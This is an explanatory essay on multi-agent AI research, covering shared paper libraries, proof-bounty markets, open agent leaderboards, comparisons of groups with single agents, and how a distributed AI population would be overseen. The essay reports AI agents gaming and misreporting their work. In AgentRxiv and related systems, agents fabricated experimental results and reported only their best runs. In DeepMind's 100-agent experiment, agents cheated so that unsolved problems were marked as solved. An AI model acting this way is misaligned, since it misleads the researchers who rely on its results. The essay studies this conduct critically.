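The best technique from the single laboratory has the model follow several lines of reasoning and combine them according to how confident it is in each. It also raised GPT-4o mini's score on medical exam questions from 74.9 to 81.6 per cent, so its benefit wasn't limited to the 500 problems. Agents could reuse it elsewhere, like the reasoning prompt that developed on science questions in *Economy of Minds*. But following several lines of reasoning takes more computation than following one. Schmidgall and Moor concede that even the better discoveries were mainly variations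 on existing methods.

The more serious problem was that some papers reported invented results. When an experiment's code failed, the program that repaired it sometimes deleted the essential part and printed realistic numbers instead. An AI reviewer scored draft papers, and probably gave higher scores to those that claimed better results. Schmidgall and Moor therefore checked the code and output by hand before they reported any accuracy. Library Learning Space describes a later investigation in which Nihar Shah and colleagues found that two systems made up data, and sometimes ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The systems were Agent Laboratory, which runs AgentRxiv's laboratories, and the AI Scientist v2. Discovering this took a lot of detective work. A library that any laboratory can add to is only as reliable as the checks on its papers, and AgentRxiv relied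 on people for these.

### Bounties for proofs

In formal mathematics, a program can do that checking. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) had agents translate about 200 pages of a topology textbook into a form that the proof checker Megalodon could verify. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 230 definitions and 393 theorems without proofs, and estimated how hard each theorem would be to prove. These estimates determined the bounties, which totalled about 45,000 simulated tokens. Four agents, two running on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and two on Claude models, then competed to earn the bounties by proving the theorems.

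To avoid duplicating work, an agent could lock a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10 per cent of its bounty in tokens. Whoever held the lock would collect the full bounty, even if another agent finished the proof. Each agent could hold at most ten locks. If an agent needed a smaller theorem, it could offer another agent a sub-bounty for proving it. All four agents would receive a bonus if the whole project finished early, so they had some reason to help one another.

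In two days and 15 hours, the four agents expanded the formal text from about 19,000 lines to 121,000, adding about 39,000 lines a day. An earlier project, in which one agent worked on the first part of the same textbook, averaged about 7,000. Each of the four agents was therefore about 1.4 times as productive as the single agent, and most of the extra speed came from using more agents. The comparison is rough because the mathematics was different and a longer proof isn't necessarily better. The experiment cost about $150.

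The agents made little use of sub-bounties, offering 709 tokens in total, under 2 per cent of the value of the original bounties. The agents that offered them collected 279 tokens by proving the theorems themselves, other agents earned 114, and 312 were still on offer at the end. Most of the cooperation was unpaid. For example, Alice proved that the fundamental group, which describes the different ways a loop can go round the holes in a space, is a group. Her proof used seven supporting theorems with bounties, five proved by her and two by Bob, and 11 small theorems that Bob had written for his own purposes and that earned him nothing.

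The four agents specialised, although nobody had assigned them areas. Bob worked mostly on how paths deform into one another, Charlie on circles and projective spaces, Alice on joining paths together, and Dave on abstract group theory. No part of the project involved all four. It is unclear whether bounties caused the specialisation, because agents that each continued from their own last proof would also settle into different areas. Running the same four agents without bounties would have helped to separate the two explanations.

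Competition could also be wasteful. Bob had nearly finished a proof of 3,716 lines but hadn't locked the theorem, because he already held ten locks. Alice replaced it with a complete proof and took the bounty. Charlie once earned bounties for wrong theorems by using the wrong version of the checker, and Brown and colleagues had to reset his balance by hand.

The agents also nearly proved Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that however you continuously move the points of a disc within itself, at least one point ends where it began. Their proof depends on a fact about the fundamental group of the circle that they couldn't prove. Brown and colleagues suspect that the original definitions of sine and cosine were part of the reason. Those definitions also allowed cosine to be 1 everywhere and sine to be 0 everywhere, so nothing useful followed from them. The rules prevented agents from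 changing the original definitions, so that no agent could make a theorem easy and collect its bounty. The agents would have had to write correct definitions alongside the faulty ones.

### One hundred agents on 71 problems

In another 2026 experiment, Google DeepMind had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempt 71 mathematics problems ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. Jack Clark writes in the newsletter *Import AI 472* that the agents could communicate through a public bulletin board and private messages, and that whenever a program accepted an agent's proof, the system added it to a library that all of them could read.

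The agents solved 37 of the problems in the first 57 minutes. This doesn't show whether sharing helped, since there was no second group of 100 agents working separately. An accepted proof removed its problem from the pool, so the library could help only with other problems that needed similar methods. Because the set included easy problems, solving 37 is weak evidence of how good the agents were at research.

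Then some agents began to cheat, and the remaining 34 problems were soon marked as solved, with results that are worthless as mathematics. The cheating spread through the library and private messages, which also carried genuine discoveries. Many agents refused to join in, and some protested. But they had no way to challenge a result or remove it from the library, and nobody was reading their complaints as they arrived.

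This is a more severe version of Zollman's problem, because false results reached everyone within minutes. A community like this needs more than one automatic check. It could treat a new result as provisional until a separate program has also tested it, and let members challenge a proof before others build on it. These rules would slow the community down, but without them most of the work on the last 34 problems was wasted.

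### EinsteinArena

EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026, comes closest to an open research community. Anyone can send an agent, and the agents can use different backbone models. Each problem has a public program that scores answers, a leaderboard, and a discussion board. Bianchi and colleagues report that by May, agents had improved on the best previous result for 11 of 15 mathematical problems.

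The most striking result came from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improved the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, because six coins fit around a seventh of the same size. Mathematicians know the exact value for only six choices of dimension. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. A mathematician raised this to 592, and AlphaEvolve then found an arrangement of 593.

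Agents on EinsteinArena looked for 594. They began with arrangements in which some spheres overlapped, and tried to reduce the total overlap to zero:

1. An agent called CHRONOS improved the early attempts slightly, but they were still far from valid.
2. Another agent, Gradient, found a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.156. Several agents spent a long time making small improvements to it.
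3. A third, alpha_omega_agents, found a new kind of arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119.
4. Several agents refined this one. KawaiiCorgi then replaced the score with a formula that was easier to minimise, noticed that the results were close to whole numbers, and rounded them. This removed the overlap completely.

This is good evidence of composition, because KawaiiCorgi started from an arrangement that another agent had found but couldn't finish. Neither agent reached the result alone, though either might have with more time. The second step also shows the danger of a public leaderboard, which may have kept agents working on the leading arrangement when a different one was better.

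The open community added one sphere to AlphaEvolve's record of 593, and work the organisers started added ten more. Bianchi and colleagues present the whole improvement as a collective achievement, but they also write that after 594 they "had agents build on" the result to reach 604. People may also have contributed in other ways, since the site doesn't collect information on who runs an agent or how much they help it.

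Several agents also contributed to progress on a problem about how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. One doubled the level of detail in the best existing answer, others refined the result, and an agent called ClaudeExplorer then quadrupled the detail. More agents adopted a useful optimisation method as others reported success with it. Together, these steps raised the record from 0.9610 to 0.9626.

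Some of the other records were tiny improvements, and not all lasted. For one arrangement of 50 points on a sphere, the score rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. A separate system, SimpleTES, soon beat EinsteinArena on another problem. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) has since reported new records in 19 dimensions from an autonomous research system. Open communities are one way for AI to make such discoveries, but there is no evidence yet that they are the best way.

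### Why a checker makes such a difference

If 100 agents work independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of proving a theorem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A perfect checker would identify any valid proof at once. Without one, the community would have 100 plausible proofs, about two of them valid, and a majority vote might reject the valid ones.

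A checker also lets strangers work together. EinsteinArena can accept an answer from an unreliable agent with an unknown owner, because a bad answer wastes only the time it takes to score. This removes much of the work of deciding whom to trust, which was part of Coase's explanation of why people form firms.

But the checker has to be very accurate. If it accepted 1 per cent of invalid proofs, it would pass about one false proof for every two valid ones in this example, and more if agents looked for its weaknesses. Bianchi and colleagues had to recalculate kissing arrangements to 80 digits because ordinary computer arithmetic was too imprecise to distinguish valid arrangements from invalid ones.

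Ju and colleagues point out that after a formal proof passes the checker, a person still has to confirm that the statement and its definitions mean what the mathematicians intended. In *Agent Hunt*, for example, Megalodon accepted the faulty definitions of sine and cosine because they broke no rule of logic.

Formal checking is just as useful to a single system. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with proofs in Lean, and warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. It attributed the manuscripts to one unreleased model. Many copies of the model may have worked at the same time, but they would be a community only if they learned from one another's results. The manuscripts are therefore better evidence of what one model can do than of what a community can.

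Experiments can settle disputes too, though more slowly. A laboratory can find out whether a nanobody binds to a virus, but it can't test millions of designs the way a computer can score millions of arrangements of spheres. AI research lies in between. A program can quickly measure accuracy on a benchmark, but as AgentRxiv showed, someone still has to confirm that the agents ran the experiment.

### Research without a reliable judge

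Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had far more members than any of these research groups. Clark wrote in *Import AI 443* that tens of thousands of agents were taking part. Popular posts included speculation that agents should treat Claude as a god, cryptocurrency scams, and warnings about security flaws in software that many agents used. Some of this may have been useful, but the agents had no shared task, and the site had no test like EinsteinArena's for whether a post was right.

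Clark described what he read on Moltbook but didn't measure its quality, so the site is weak evidence about what a large population of agents could discover. He wondered what would happen if someone trained future models on the posts that contained rich discussion or provably solved real problems. Finding the posts that solved problems would first require a way to check the solutions.

Research papers are harder to judge because they can look convincing and still be poor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had coding agents carry out projects from the first idea to the finished paper, with very little guidance. They stress that completing a paper is different from writing a good one. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked agents to work on two questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents did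 all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that the agents were weaker at judgement than at programming.

Choosing which question to work on is the hardest decision to check. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 propose new conjectures based on 30 mathematics papers. For each paper, one agent first mapped how related theorems built on one another, while a second could search in any way. Three AI judges preferred the first agent's conjecture in 50 of 90 comparisons and the second's in 29, with 11 ties. They rated the first agent's conjectures as more significant but less likely to be true.

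A mathematician compared 12 of the pairs without knowing which agent had written which conjecture, and agreed with the majority of the AI judges on nine. About six agreements would be expected by chance. This is encouraging, but 12 choices by one person are a weak basis for letting AI judges decide what thousands of agents should work on.

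## Whether groups of agents outperform one agent given the same computation

A group of agents usually uses more computation than one agent, and more computation helps a single agent too. Suppose an agent solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, and a program can recognise a correct answer. If five such agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, the same as for one agent that makes five independent attempts. Using a group therefore helps only if the five agents do better than one agent given five times the computation.

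Many experiments that compare a group of agents with a single agent don't give both the same computation. *Economy of Minds*, for example, didn't equalise computation in any of its five tests. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that groups typically write more reasoning and call the model more often. They cite Anthropic's view that much of the apparent advantage of groups comes from this extra computation. If a single agent would improve as much with the same extra computation, a company has little reason to maintain a population of agents for work that one agent can do.

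Equal computation is also hard to define. Suppose one agent writes 10,000 tokens, while each member of a group of five writes 2,000 and then reads what the other four wrote. Both write 10,000 tokens in total, but the group also reads 40,000. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the group costs 1.8 times as much as the single agent. It will also finish much sooner. Which one performs better may therefore depend on whether a researcher equalises tokens written, money or time.

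### Small groups on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of up to four on tasks that take several steps and require tools. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested each model alone and in four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, the agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs together without comparing them.
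- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, the agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but its members can also send each other some messages.

The latest version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. These are the average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
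|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Jobs done by typing commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
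| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The centralised group did 81 per cent better than the single agent in financial analysis, while the four groups did 39 to 70 per cent worse in planning. The average change over all the tasks and groups was −0.3 per cent, which is a poor guide to any particular task. The differences of a few points in fixing software and typing commands are unreliable because each of those tests used only 20 tasks.

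The financial groups worked much like the four agents in the earlier financial report. One agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the company's operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and tended not to search widely enough.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The group then spent much of its budget on messages about this three-step job.

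The independent agents never communicated, yet they gained about 20 points in financial analysis, compared with 28 for the centralised group. Most of the centralised group's gain may therefore have come from searching more widely, which one agent could also do with more computation. Coordination would account for the other eight or so.

It is unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total number of steps, so a single agent had more rounds of reasoning than each member of a group. They also describe the token budgets as matched, but they report overheads of 58 per cent for independent groups, 263 for decentralised, 285 for centralised and 515 for hybrid, which would mean that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent. If so, the losses in planning are even worse than they look, and the gain in financial analysis is less impressive.

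### Whether groups help less as agents improve

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results. It predicts that adding agents tends to reduce the success rate once a single agent succeeds at a task more than about 45 per cent of the time. In financial analysis, the models that scored lower alone gained more from working in centralised groups. Google's models went from 28 to 74 per cent, and OpenAI's went from 46.5 to 79 per cent.

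Part of this is arithmetic, since an agent that scores 35 per cent could almost triple its score, while one that scores 63 per cent can raise its score by at most 59 per cent. But the formula also predicts that groups will score lower than a single agent whose score is above the threshold, and there is fairly strong evidence that groups do relatively worse when the single agent is good (p = 0.004).

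The 45 per cent figure is much less certain. It comes from dividing the estimated effect of adding agents, 0.040, by the strength of that pattern, 0.236. The estimated effect could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be far from 45 per cent. Office work is also a counterexample, because decentralised groups improved on agents that already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

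The full formula accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in results that it wasn't fitted to. A simpler one, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36 per cent. The full formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It correctly identified the best of the five arrangements in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 20 per cent for random choice.

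If the pattern holds, groups will lose their advantage on one task after another as models improve, though they may still help with tasks that are too hard for any single agent. One of Drexler's critics expected assemblies of parts to lose their advantage over single networks in the same way.

### What goes wrong inside a group

Groups can fail in ways that a single agent can't. Kim and colleagues use a classification by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways that groups of language models fail and sorted them into problems of specification, misalignment between agents, and verification. In the financial report, for example, agent A might ask for last year's revenue without saying whether it means the calendar year or the company's financial year. Agent C might send figures in thousands that D reads as millions, or A might accept D's chart without checking it. A single agent can also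 misunderstand its instructions or fail to check its work, but it doesn't have to interpret another agent's messages.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites Cemri and colleagues for the claim that groups of agents fail on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. We can't tell from this whether forming a group was a mistake unless we also know how often one agent fails on the same tasks. In the Minecraft tests, even the single agent failed 43 per cent of the time.

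Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in independent groups, 7.8 in decentralised ones, 5.1 in hybrid ones and 4.4 in centralised ones, where the orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. This factor measures how much extra work failures of coordination create, estimated from the tokens that the agents use, rather than how often groups fail. Independent groups failed 63.0 per cent of the time and single agents 53.4 per cent, so the groups failed about 1.2 times as often. The error factor didn't significantly help to predict success when the formula also included the other measures of coordination.

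Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compare the losses in groups of agents to the Ringelmann effect. Max Ringelmann, a French engineer, found that when people pull on a rope together, each pulls less hard than they would alone. They may try less hard, or they may pull at slightly different moments. AI agents probably lose more from poor coordination than from reduced effort. If two agents run the same web search, both do the work, but the group learns no more than if only one had searched.

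*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined groups of agents that build applications. It found that adding agents reduced the number of tokens each one used until there were about eight, after which the number per agent rose again. But eight agents may still use more tokens in total than one. For example, if one agent working alone needs 100,000 tokens and each agent in a group of eight needs 40,000, the group uses 3.2 times as many tokens.

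### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela controlled one part of the computation by giving a single agent and a group of agents the same maximum number of thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model uses for reasoning, not counting its instructions or final answer.

They expected the single agent to do better because messages lose information. Suppose a client wants to know which of four equally likely companies made an acquisition. One agent reads the documents and identifies the company, but tells a second agent only that the buyer is a bank. If two of the four companies are banks, the second agent can't be right more than half the time, however intelligent it is.

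More generally, let Y be the correct answer, C everything the first agent has in its context, and M a message that it writes from C. If I(Y; X) is the amount of information that X gives about Y, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

This is called the data processing inequality. An agent that has C could write the message M itself and then answer exactly as the receiver would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the receiver's.

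The argument is sound, but it applies only if one agent can have all of C, which it can't if some of the data is confidential. It also compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, and real models don't use long contexts perfectly. If the second agent can read the documents as well as the message, it has lost no information. The argument is strongest when each agent has to rely on another agent's summary.

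### Results with equal budgets

The tests used questions that require several facts in sequence. For example, a model must identify a composer and then the composer's university before it can say when that university opened. Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on two sets of questions. They compared a single agent with five kinds of group. In a sequential group, a planner split the question into steps, several agents worked through them in order, and another agent put the answer together. In a debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In an ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer. These are the average scores for the single agent and those three kinds of group.

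| Maximum thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential group | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The models did hardly any useful reasoning with 100 tokens. At every larger budget, the single agent scored best or statistically tied for best. Its score improved little beyond 1,000 tokens, and by 10,000 its lead over debates and ensembles had almost disappeared. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, debate scored 45.8 per cent at the largest budget and one agent scored 42.8, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The evidence that groups gave no reliable advantage on these questions is stronger than the evidence that they made results much worse.

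A model may also use less than its full budget. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 300 when it worked alone, while the sequential group averaged about 500 or more. The group did roughly twice as much thinking but scored lower, 28.7 per cent compared with 33.1 per cent for the single model.

The single agent and the group sometimes failed on different questions. Of the 1,175 questions, both got 265 right, the single agent alone got another 124, and the group alone got another 72. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39.2 per cent. The group tended to consider more people and places, which sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed. At other times it strayed from the question, and in 23 cases it mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning but gave a different final answer. A reliable way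 to check answers might therefore be more useful than either arrangement alone.

According to the information argument, groups should do better when a single agent can't use its context well. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 per cent the sequential group was clearly better. Masking tokens instead gave a similar result. The group may have been better at sorting the surviving information and keeping its reasoning focused.

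Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics made the context longer, but the single agent stayed ahead throughout. It also kept a small lead when 70 per cent of the tokens were deleted. The group won only when the text was severely damaged, which is unusual in office documents, although badly scanned records might come close.

These questions gave the agents little work to divide, since they all drew on the same model's knowledge and none had special tools. Tran and Kiela don't claim that their result covers groups that use tools, and it doesn't contradict the large gain in financial analysis, where agents could search different sources at the same time. But it weakens the idea that a group reasons better simply because its members discuss the problem.

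### How output grows with the number of agents

The experiments by Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, which is a very small population. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at how groups scale in his post *Swarm scaling* (2026). Imas and colleagues use his results to estimate how the output of AI agents grows as more of them work together. They write the relationship as a power law:

output of n agents = output of one agent × n^γ.

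If the exponent γ is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles their output. The estimates taken from Ord range from 0.48 to 0.68, so output grows more slowly than the number of agents. The table gives a group's output as a multiple of one agent's.

| Agents | γ = 0.48 | γ = 0.60 | γ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 22.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.5 | 63.1 | 109.6 |

If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.6, a hundred agents produce about 16 times as much as one, so each contributes about 16 per cent of what it would produce alone. Doubling the number of agents multiplies output by about 1.5, so it takes more than three times as many agents to double output.

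Each new agent brings its own computation, so an exponent of this kind doesn't show how a group performs against one agent given the same computation. A group of n agents should instead be compared with one agent that reasons for n times as long. Imas and colleagues cite Ord, as well as Bertalanič and Fortuna, for the finding that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of extending a single agent's reasoning. On this evidence, somebody with more computation available should usually let one agent think for longer before adding another.

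The meaning of the exponent also depends on how output is measured. An agent that scores 50 per cent on a test can't score 16 times as much, so the figure can't refer to test scores in general. It makes more sense for counts, such as pages translated or theorems proved, though these can mislead too. In *Agent Hunt*, four agents wrote about 5.6 times as many lines a day as one. That would imply an exponent of 1.24, far above Ord's range, but the comparison was too rough to show that the agents gained from working together.

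### Time, memory and training

A group might be worth the extra computation because it finishes sooner. If a hundred agents do 16 times as much work as one, they can finish in a day what would take one agent 16 days. They use 100 agent-days of computation instead of 16, about six times as much, but a company with an urgent problem might pay for that. Imas and colleagues accept that Ord's exponents leave out the value of speed and so probably understate how much AI teams are worth.

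The time saved depends on how much of the job agents can do in parallel. If a fifth of it has to happen in sequence, a hundred perfectly coordinated agents can finish at most about 4.8 times as fast as one agent (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100)). Adding another million agents would raise this to just under five. Agents can easily divide up a search of company filings, but much of the planning in Minecraft is hard to divide.

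A group may also help with memory, because a single agent has to work from summaries once its reasoning no longer fits in its context window. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord notes that the usual curves of performance against reasoning length stop before the limits of modern context windows. GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of a million tokens, and Ord expects thinking beyond that point to help a little less. With many millions of tokens, adding agents might become competitive with making one agent think for longer.

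But Ord also points out that the group has a similar difficulty. Ten agents could each reason for 900,000 tokens without filling their own context windows, but none could read everything the others had written. They would have to exchange summaries, which may lose about as much as one agent's summary of its own work. He thinks the data already includes the loss from exchanging summaries, at least for short reasoning, but not yet the loss when a single agent summarises its own work. The data may therefore be too favourable to single agents on very long jobs, although nobody has measured by how much.

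Most of the models in these groups had probably received little training in working together. If developers trained agents together, the agents might learn what to send each other, when to interrupt and whose work to trust. *Organizing Intelligence* draws on a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, discussed groups of agents with Dwarkesh Patel. OpenAI's researchers find it hard to get agents to coordinate productively, even when thousands of them work on open mathematical problems. In training, the agents readily settle into working independently instead of dividing up the work.

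An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose two agents solve a problem 75 per cent of the time when they ignore each other, and would solve it 90 per cent of the time if they divided the work well. If only one of them tries to cooperate, it does half the problem and waits for the other agent to do the rest, which never happens, and the success rate falls to 50 per cent. Training that makes small improvements to one agent at a time will never get from 75 to 90 per cent, because the first step towards cooperation lowers the success rate. The developers would have to change both agents together or reward them for cooperating before it improves their results.

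Imas and colleagues report that Brown attributes less than 10 per cent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents getting better at long tasks. This is his estimate rather than a measurement, but he can see work that outsiders can't. It fits the other evidence that most progress has come from better models. It is weaker evidence of what a group could achieve if somebody found a good way to train one.

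### Mosaic intelligence

*Organizing Intelligence* also contains an economic model of when a team can outperform a more capable individual. Firms in the model can employ people, AI agents or both. Each worker has a skill level for each kind of task and a separate coordination score, which determines how well a firm functions as it adds members.

In the main example, every job needs both coding and writing. Coders have skills of (9, 1), meaning 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have (1, 9). The example measures competence by the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either skill is low:

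competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing).

A coder alone scores 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of both has average skills of (5, 5) and scores 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence, and it is a case of composition because the team is far more competent than any of its members. A team of only coders still scores 1.8, however many it has, because copies share the same weakness. Hong and Page's clones got stuck for a similar reason.

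The advantage depends on using the harmonic mean, which assumes that a job suffers badly when one skill is weak. With an ordinary average, a coder would score (9 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5, and working with a writer would add nothing to competence. The harmonic mean is reasonable for a program that needs documentation, because the program is of little use if nobody can understand it. It would be a poor choice for two jobs that a firm could sell separately.

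Specialists can also easily lose their advantage. A worker with a coding skill of 9 needs a writing skill of only about 3.5 to match the mixed team's score of 5. A laboratory that can make a model tolerable at its weakest skill may therefore not need a partner model, even one that writes far better. This is a serious problem for the population view, because laboratories constantly work on their models' weaknesses.

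### How large a team should be

To decide how many workers a firm should have, Imas and colleagues assume that dividing the work helps a lot at first and then less and less, while each new colleague takes up some of everybody's attention. For a firm with m workers whose average coordination is c, their example uses

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

The middle term is the benefit of dividing the work. As long as c is below 1, the last term is a cost that grows with the firm. At the best size, adding slightly more labour brings a proportional benefit of 1.75/(1 + m)² and an equal cost of (1 − c)/(1 + m). Solving for m gives

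best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

Coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or 6. A firm of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 units per worker, compared with 5.0 in a firm of six coders and 3.6 for a coder working alone. Twelve specialists produce more as two firms of six (165.3 units in total) than as one firm of twelve (158.9). Doubling everyone's competence would double a firm's output without changing its best size.

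In the model, testing agents one at a time can also undervalue some of them. A third kind of worker, a coordinator, has skills of only (1, 1) but a coordination of 0.97. It would produce about 2.3 units alone and come last in any test of coding or writing. But adding a coordinator to a firm of six specialists raises the firm's output from about 82.7 units to 91.0. An AI agent that only kept others from duplicating work might be similarly valuable even if it scored poorly on a benchmark.

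The best firm size grows very quickly as coordination approaches 1, from 16.5 at 0.9 to 174 at 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size. Each worker gains more from extra colleagues than it loses by dealing with them, so output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and a single giant firm takes over any market large enough to buy what it makes.

In the model, many separate teams coexist because large teams coordinate badly. This is awkward for the population view, because if AI agents became good enough at working together, one organisation would absorb the others and trade between organisations would shrink or disappear, much as Hadfield and Koh suggested.

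Imas and colleagues think AI agents could cross this threshold because copies of one model share the same weights, can pass on their complete working state and can pursue the same objective. These advantages are strongest for identical copies, which can't form a mosaic because they all have the same skills. Agents in a population of specialists therefore need skills that differ enough to be worth combining, while remaining similar enough to combine them easily.

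### What is assumed and what is measured

The model shows what would follow from different kinds of AI progress, but not which kind will happen. The skills of 9 and 1, the coordination scores and the value of 1.75 are invented. Imas and colleagues call the formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'", although their general results need only weaker assumptions. They also say their scenarios are not forecasts.

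In a very large firm, the benefit of dividing the work has levelled off and total output grows roughly as m^c, so coordination, c, plays the same part as Ord's measured exponent, γ. Putting his range of 0.48 to 0.68 into the formula for the best size gives about 2.4 to 4.5 agents. These figures aren't a recommendation for how many agents to use, because nobody estimated the 1.75 from AI agents. In small groups, the measured exponent would also include some of the benefit of dividing the work, so true coordination could be lower than the exponent. It is safer to conclude that coordination among the agents Ord looked at was well below the point where larger groups become more productive per member.

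To find out whether this is changing, Imas and colleagues want benchmarks that measure how output grows with the number of identical copies when each copy has a fixed amount of computation. They also want researchers to track coordination across generations of models while keeping total computation the same. Testing the population view would require running the same tests on agents that differ, and comparing the group with a single agent that has the group's total computation and all the tools and data its members are free to share. If the mixed group still did better, extra computation couldn't be the reason.

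## How a distributed general intelligence would differ in its goals, testing and oversight

If a mixed group of agents did outperform one agent using the same amount of computation, companies would have a reason to build general AI as a population of agents. Most safety methods would then need rethinking. Tomašev and colleagues point out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or testing it for dangerous abilities before release, assumes one system with one developer. A population of agents would differ from a single system in four main ways.

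| | Single general system | Ecology of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds its goals | the system itself, as a result of its training | each agent has its own, and the group may have none |
| How people test its ability | the developer tests it before release | nobody owns the whole, and its membership keeps changing |
| Who answers for its acts | mainly the developer and the user | many owners, each for a small part |
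| How people correct or stop it | retrain it or switch it off | replace agents, change the rules of trade or halt the market |

### When a group has goals of its own

List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a company can literally want to expand into Brazil, for example. He counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its accounts, its strategy and its staff.

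List argues that some groups are agents, on the evidence that we can't explain their behaviour well in any other way. Economists, for example, routinely predict what a firm will do by treating it as a single decision-maker that pursues profit. The pedestrians in a street aren't an agent, because their separate errands explain everything they do. Even workers who act together in a strike needn't be an agent. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense in terms of common goals.

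By this standard, the pipeline that writes the financial report could be an agent, because everything it does serves the orchestrator's plan. It is less clear whether an ecology could be one.

### Judgements that no member holds

A group's conclusions can differ from those of its members even if it follows their votes exactly. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows this with a court of three judges. The same could happen to three AI agents that manage a fund and have agreed to buy a company's shares only if the shares are cheap and the accounts are sound.

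| | Are the shares cheap? | Are the accounts sound? | Should the fund buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | no | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This is an example of the discursive dilemma: each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The fund won't buy if its agents vote only on the conclusion, but it will buy if they vote on the premises and the conclusion is worked out from those votes, even though two of the three agents think it shouldn't.

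With a third premise, the fund can reach a conclusion that every agent rejects. Suppose the fund should buy only if the client can also afford the risk, and each agent doubts a different premise. Each premise then passes by two votes to one, so a fund that votes on premises will buy the shares, although anyone who had asked the agents separately would have expected it not to.

If each agent answered each question by tossing a coin, the conflict in the table would arise in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 per cent. In 6 cases out of 512, or 1.2 per cent, the fund would reach a conclusion that all three agents reject. Real agents don't answer at random, and copies of one model that agreed on everything would never face the dilemma. But even a rare conflict would come up often in an ecology that made millions of decisions a day.

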